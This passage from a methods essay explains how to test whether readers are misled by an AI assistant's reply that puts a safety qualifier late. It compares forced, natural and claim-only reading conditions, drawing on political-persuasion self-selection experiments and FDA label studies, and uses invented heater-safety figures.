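Cutting the text is more promising, because a model that receives only the opening sentence cannot use the date restriction. Its answers could stand in for those of owners who read only the claim, but the developer would still need real people to measure how many owners stop there (62% in the invented example). Assuming the model never misread the full reply, the simulated misled rate would be 62% if it always took the "yes" to cover a heater from 2021, and zero if it always answered that it couldn't tell. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model makes the same assumptions as people when information is missing,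 and a model that has processed many pages of safety advice might be more cautious than a tired owner.

Eye-movement data could help a developer decide which words to cut from the text a simulated reader sees. Bolliger and colleagues describe models trained on eye-movement recordings that can generate a plausible sequence of eye stops for a new text. A developer could use one to choose which words to give a language model acting as the reader. However, a model trained on EMTeC would learn from people who expected a question after every text, and the corrected recordings leave out their first glances around the page. It would simulate the experiment's participants, who read more carefully than the users the developer wants to know about.

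Researchers have repeatedly found that language models can help predict how long people spend on a word, because people tend to take longer over words that are hard to predict from the context. But a model that predicts these times well, or even matches people's eye movements, could still fail to predict what people believe after reading the sentence.

The developer therefore has to compare the simulated reader's mistakes with those of people who read the same texts naturally. A similar average score would be weak evidence, since she could produce one by making the model answer wrongly at random. A better test would include one reply with a late qualifier and another with a misleading remark near the end. Random errors would raise the misled rate for both. A model that imitated skimming would have to make more mistakes than a forced panel on the first reply and fewer on the second.

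## Designs that measure both forced and natural reading

A researcher can measure how far a forced panel's result differs from the result under natural reading by randomly assigning people to one condition or the other in the same experiment. Persuasion researchers have done something similar with news and political advertising because they faced the same problem.

### Letting some participants choose what they see

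In 1959, the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments often found that a message changed people's opinions, while surveys found that campaigns changed few. He attributed part of the difference to exposure, since an experimenter gives the message to everyone in the room, while a campaign mainly reaches people who choose to pay attention to it, many of whom already agree. Both findings could therefore be correct for the people measured.

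In *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) proposed adding a choice condition to an ordinary randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign each participant to see the message, not see it, or choose whether to see it.

Suppose 41% of the people given a choice decide to see the message. The other 59% don't see it, and neither does anyone in the control group. Because people are assigned to groups at random, about 59% of the control group would also have declined the message, and their average answer should match that of the people who did decline. Any difference in the average answer between the choice group and the control group must come from the people who want to see the message. Dividing that difference by 0.41 gives the message's effect on them. Comparing the choice group with the group that had to see the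 message gives the effect on people who would have declined it.

The documentation for *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, a statistics package on CRAN, includes data from their study of attack advertising. Democrats in the control group gave John McCain an average of 30.6 on a feeling thermometer, where higher numbers are warmer. Those in the choice group, 41% of whom chose to see the advertising, gave him about 26.5. The estimated effect on people who wanted to see it is therefore a drop of about 10 points. For those who would have avoided it, the estimate is a rise of 1 point.

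People who chose the advertising rated McCain 2.3 points higher than those who declined it, so a simple comparison would have given an effect in the opposite direction. All of these estimates are very uncertain. The standard errors of the two effects are 9.7 and 7.1 points, so neither differs reliably from zero.

The method also depends on there being only two options. *Persuading the enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019) describes two earlier designs by Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson that offered liberal news, conservative news or entertainment. In one, half of the participants received an option at random and the other half chose. The researchers could estimate how choice changed the overall result, but not the effect on people who preferred each option, because they didn't know what the first half would have chosen. In the other, they asked all participants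 which option they preferred and then assigned the options at random. This gave separate effects for people with different preferences, but only if people would have chosen what they said they would.

De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues combined the two designs in an online experiment with 7,298 Americans. They first asked participants whether they would choose to read Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. After unrelated questions and tasks, they randomly assigned half the participants to read an article from one of these sources and let the other half choose. The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical, except that one opposed legalising marijuana and the other supported it. Participants then answered ten questions about drug policy, which the researchers combined into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

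Among people who had to read an assigned article, those who preferred entertainment were 0.04 more conservative after reading Fox than after reading MSNBC. The difference was 0.035 for those who preferred Fox and a statistically insignificant 0.018 for those who preferred MSNBC. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues conclude that people who would normally avoid partisan news may be the easiest to persuade, but 0.04 and 0.035 are too close to rank those two groups with much confidence. The comparison with free choice is clearer. People who chose Fox were 0.16 more conservative than people who chose MSNBC, so most of that gap probably reflected who chose each article rather than the effect of reading it.

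The researchers could also check whether people chose the source they had named earlier, and between 81% and 84% did. Even with this much consistency, the researchers could not rule out a zero effect in any group without making assumptions about the people who switched. For people who preferred entertainment, the estimated effect could disappear if the average opinions of those who said they would choose it and those who actually chose it differed by only 0.02.

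Choices also depend on the alternatives. In a pretest with several entertainment articles, so many people picked entertainment that the researchers would have needed a much larger sample to study the rest. *When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2025) uses a hypothetical example to show that changing the alternative can reverse such a study's conclusion. Srinivasan instead asked people for the smallest payment they would accept to watch a one-minute advertisement, using a procedure that rewards honest answers. Across 812 people, an advertisement for gun control had no reliable effect on how important they considered the issue. Among roughly the third who asked for the least money, it raised the issue by 0.33 places in a ranking of five, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.66.

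Putting a price on reading the heater reply would measure willingness to open it, but not where someone stops reading. Srinivasan's point about alternatives still applies, because a panellist who stops reading moves on to the next page of a survey, whereas a heater owner who stops may be able to go to bed.

Leeper (2017), in *How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?*, found that random assignment hides differences between people who would choose different messages. A forced panel's result likewise averages over people who would have read the heater reply to the end and people who would have stopped at "yes", and these two groups may not find the date restriction equally clear.

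### Understanding a drug label and using the drug

Drug regulators take a different approach, testing comprehension and use in separate studies. When a company wants to sell a medicine without a prescription, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may want several kinds of consumer study. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) covers the kind that tests how well people understand the proposed label. In a self-selection study, people use the label to decide whether the medicine is suitable for them. An actual-use study examines what people do with the medicine under real conditions.

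According to FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013), a correct decision about suitability does not necessarily predict correct use. An invented application for a heartburn tablet shows how the results can come apart. The label says that people with diabetes must not take the tablet and that nobody should take more than one a day. In the comprehension study, 96% of participants answer questions about both rules correctly. The company then asks 500 people, 100 of whom have diabetes, whether they could take the tablet themselves:

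| | No diabetes | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| "I can take it" | 380 | 30 |
| "I can't take it" | 20 | 70 |

Overall, 90% decide correctly, but 30 of the 100 people with diabetes choose a tablet they should avoid, perhaps because they think mild diabetes doesn't count. The FDA lets a company base its main result on everyone, on those who choose the tablet, or on those who must not take it, depending on what the greatest concern is. For this tablet, the last group would be the sensible choice.

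Suppose the 380 people without diabetes who said they could take the tablet use it at home, and 57 of them take a second tablet when the first doesn't work. They could all state the daily limit before the study, so clearer wording would do little for them, though smaller packs might help.

Questions about the heater reply should make the same distinctions. A question that begins "According to the answer" tests only comprehension, whereas "Is it okay to leave your own heater on overnight?" also tests whether an owner applies the restriction to herself. She may understand the restriction but assume that her heater is new without checking the label underneath. To avoid giving a hint, the researcher should ask about the manufacture date only after the question about her own heater, just as the FDA recommends asking about medical history after the decision. The FDA's suggested follow-up, "Why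 do you say that?", would help distinguish an owner who missed the restriction from one who thought it didn't apply to her.

The FDA separates comprehension from use, but the earlier studies still involve forced exposure. In self-selection studies, participants should have good light, enough time to read and access to the label throughout, although the researcher shouldn't prompt them to look at it again. A shopper may read only the front of the box. An actual-use study can include people like that, but a wrong dose alone doesn't show whether they missed the instruction, forgot it or ignored it.

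The FDA also recommends improving a label through comprehension testing before running a self-selection study. The same order makes sense for AI text because a small forced panel can find a sentence that confuses careful readers, and the developer can rewrite it before paying for a larger test of natural reading.

### Three versions of the reading conditions

For the heater reply, a researcher could randomly assign people to three groups, or arms. In every arm, people decide whether to put a Norvik 200 or an oil-filled radiator in a guest bedroom, using an AI assistant's reply about each.

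| Arm | How participants see the Norvik reply | What the misled rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | The whole reply, with an instruction to read carefully and a minimum time on the page | Misreading among people who have read the claim and the qualifier |
| Natural | The whole reply, with no instruction about how to read it and a "continue" button that works immediately | Misreading among people who read as much as they like |
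| Claim-only | Only the opening sentence | Misreading caused by the claim without its qualifier |

After participants choose a heater, the replies disappear. Everyone answers an open question about what the reply said, then the closed question about a unit from 2021, with "not sure" as an option. The researcher uses the same wording and delay in every arm. She keeps everyone in the results, since excluding people who missed the date would remove the natural skimmers.

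In the natural arm she also records how far people read. For a short reply, this requires an eye tracker or a webcam. For a long reply, scrolling can at least show which paragraphs a participant never reached. She should not ask participants how much they read, because people often overstate it.

Suppose the results match the earlier invented figures, with 12% of the forced arm and 60% of the claim-only arm misreading the reply. The gaze records from the natural arm show that 33% of people read both passages and 62% read only the claim. The researcher can then estimate the natural misled rate by weighting the two results by these shares:

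> 0.33 × 12% + 0.62 × 60% = 41%

She also measures the same rate directly, from the answers of people in the natural arm. If that rate is also about 41%, the result fits the explanation that people misread the reply because they don't reach the date. If it is much higher, people may be reading the date without taking it in. If it is much lower, people who stop at "yes" may be more cautious than the claim-only arm suggests.

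Someone who stops reading early knows that more text follows and may suspect that it contains conditions, while someone in the claim-only arm may think that the one sentence is the whole reply. The researcher could show the claim-only arm the full layout with everything after the opening blurred. Participants would then see that more text follows, though the blur might make them suspicious.

Errors in the gaze records affect the weights. If the software wrongly records that one in five claim-only readers saw the date, the shares become about 45% and 50%, and the estimate falls from 41% to 35%. A researcher couldn't detect this mistake from the estimate alone, which is a good reason to question people in the natural arm as well as track their eyes.

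A fourth arm, with the opening claim removed from the reply, could serve as the control group. The reply with the misleading remark about extension leads has no qualifier to separate from the claim, so the researcher needs only a forced arm, a natural arm and a control arm with the remark removed.

### When people who skip the qualifier are different

The weighted estimate of 41% assumes that people who stop at the claim would respond to it as everyone else does. But the 60% in the claim-only arm is an average that includes people who would have read on if they could, perhaps because they distrust a simple "yes".

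Suppose only 40% of the people who read on would misread the opening on its own, compared with about 71% of those who stop there by choice, and only 5% of those who read on would misread the full reply. The two artificial arms could still average 60% and 12%, but the true natural rate would be about 45%. If people who read on were instead more prone to misreading than average, the true rate could be below 41%.

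The natural arm can reveal this difference, but its result can match the estimate even when the groups differ. Skimmers might be unusually cautious about the claim, which lowers the natural rate, while people who read the date quickly might fail to understand it, which raises the rate by the same amount.

When everyone reads the opening claim, the three arms form the design that Gaines and Kuklinski proposed. The forced arm receives the qualifier, the claim-only arm does not, and people in the natural arm choose whether to read it. Suppose 35% of the natural arm read the date, 45% of the whole arm misread the reply, and misreading is 33 percentage points lower in the forced arm. Only the 65% who would have skipped the date can account for that difference, so reading it reduces misreading among them by 33 ÷ 0.65, or about 51 points. Comparing the claim-only and natural arms in the same way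 gives a reduction of about 43 points among people who read the date by choice.

This calculation assumes that forced reading affects people only by showing them the date. If the instruction to read carefully also makes them think harder, some of the 51 points come from the extra thought, and moving the date to the first sentence would achieve less than calculated.

The method fails when some people read neither passage, because the forced arm then adds both the claim and the qualifier for them. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues solved a similar problem by asking about preferences in advance. Here, the researcher could record how each person reads an unrelated AI reply before assigning anyone to an arm, without asking questions about the reply afterwards. This is a better substitute than asking "How much of this reply would you read?", which would probably work badly. She could then compare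 people with similar habits across all three arms, and use the natural arm to check how often the earlier habit predicts whether someone reaches the date. It may predict less well than the 81% to 84% for news sources, because how closely people read depends so much on the text and the task.

A developer who has reading records for real users but cannot question them can still calculate limits on their misled rate from the forced and claim-only arms, if the participants resemble her users. Suppose that 62 of 100 users read only the claim and 33 read both passages. Based on the claim-only arm, the opening alone would mislead 60 of the 100. At most 38 of those 60 can be outside the group that read only the claim, so at least 22 must be in it. The misled rate is therefore at least 22%, however much that group differs from the other users.

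At the other extreme, all 60 could be among the users who stop at the claim, and the 12 who misread the full reply could all be among those who read both passages. The upper limit is then 72%. It falls to 60% if reading the date never misleads anyone whom the opening alone would not have misled.

The range from 22% to 72% is wide, but even its lower end is above the forced panel's 12%. For this reply, the developer could conclude that forced reading understates misreading without assuming that skimmers and careful readers are alike. She would still have to assume that seeing only the claim has the same effect as choosing to stop reading after it.

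De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues narrowed their limits by assuming that the groups differed by no more than a chosen amount. The developer could make a similar assumption. If people with a given reading pattern differ from everyone else by at most 20 percentage points in how often they misread the same passages, the misled rate must be between about 32% and 50%. She should show how the range changes with this assumption, because she can't learn from the experiment whether 20 points is large enough.

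### How many people the test needs

The number of participants depends mainly on the size of the difference that the researcher wants to detect. Suppose she wants to distinguish a misled rate of 12% in the forced arm from 20% in the natural arm. She accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference in either direction when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The FDA recommends at least 80% power and uses the same two-sided error rate. A standard approximation for the number of people in each arm is

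> n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.16 × 0.84) + 0.84 × √(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.80)]² ÷ 0.08²

The 0.16 is the average of the two rates, and the 0.08 is the difference between them. The formula gives about 330 people per arm, or roughly 990 for all three. A more cautious version, which accounts for people being counted in whole numbers, gives about 355 per arm.

Detecting a difference as large as the one in the invented heater example, 12% versus 41%, would take only about 36 people per arm. But a developer comparing two layouts under natural reading, with misled rates of 41% and 36%, would need nearly 1,500 people per layout.

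With 330 people per arm, the estimates for particular groups are less precise than the overall rates. The margin of error would be about 10 points either way for the 51-point reduction among people who skip the date, and about 22 points either way for the 43-point reduction among the smaller group who read it by choice. If only 35% of people in the natural arm reach the date, the researcher has to recruit about 940 people for that arm to get 330 who do.

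Comparing the weighted estimate with the natural arm also requires a large sample. With 330 people per arm, a difference between 41% and 45% could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take roughly five times as many people in each arm, even with error-free eye tracking.

### What the natural arm costs and when to use it

A natural arm produces more cases of no uptake than a forced one (17% instead of 8% in the earlier invented figures), and researchers learn little from these cases about how to improve the wording. Participants' motives and surroundings also vary more, and some will pause halfway through reading to answer a message. A researcher who tries to reduce this variation with instructions and timers will gradually turn the natural arm into a forced one.

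Even without instructions, participants know that they are in a study, and the webcam makes it obvious. Srinivasan notes that little direct evidence shows whether choices in experiments predict choices elsewhere. In his study, the payment people asked for was only modestly related to how often they said they skipped advertisements.

People who volunteer may also differ from those who don't. List (2026) argues in *Two Selection Problems, One Bias Term* that signing up for an experiment creates the same mathematical bias as letting participants choose their own treatment. Random assignment makes the three arms comparable with one another, but it doesn't make participants representative of the assistant's users. If people who enjoy careful reading are more likely to join panels, even the natural arm will understate how many users skip the date.

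The developer can partly correct for this by taking the weights from real users. Suppose everyone reads the opening claim, but only 15% of users reach the date, compared with 35% of the natural arm. If 12% of people who read both passages are misled, and 60% of those who read only the claim, the estimated misled rate is 43% for the panel and 53% for users. This corrects for how far people read, but not for differences between panelists and users in what they already know about heaters. She could also question a random sample of users after they finish with the reply, although those who respond would again be volunteers.

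Each arm is useful for a different decision. A writer who wants to know whether the sentence about March 2023 is clear should use the forced arm. A regulator who wants to know whether "yes" conveys an unconditional promise can use the claim-only arm, after subtracting a control group's answers. Anyone estimating how many owners will conclude that an old heater is safe needs the natural arm, as does a company that wants to report how often its users misread its answers.

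The developer needs both the forced and the natural arm to decide how to repair the reply. If the error rate is 12% in the forced arm and 41% in the natural arm, she should start by moving the date restriction into the first sentence. If it is 40% in both, she should start by rewriting the restriction.
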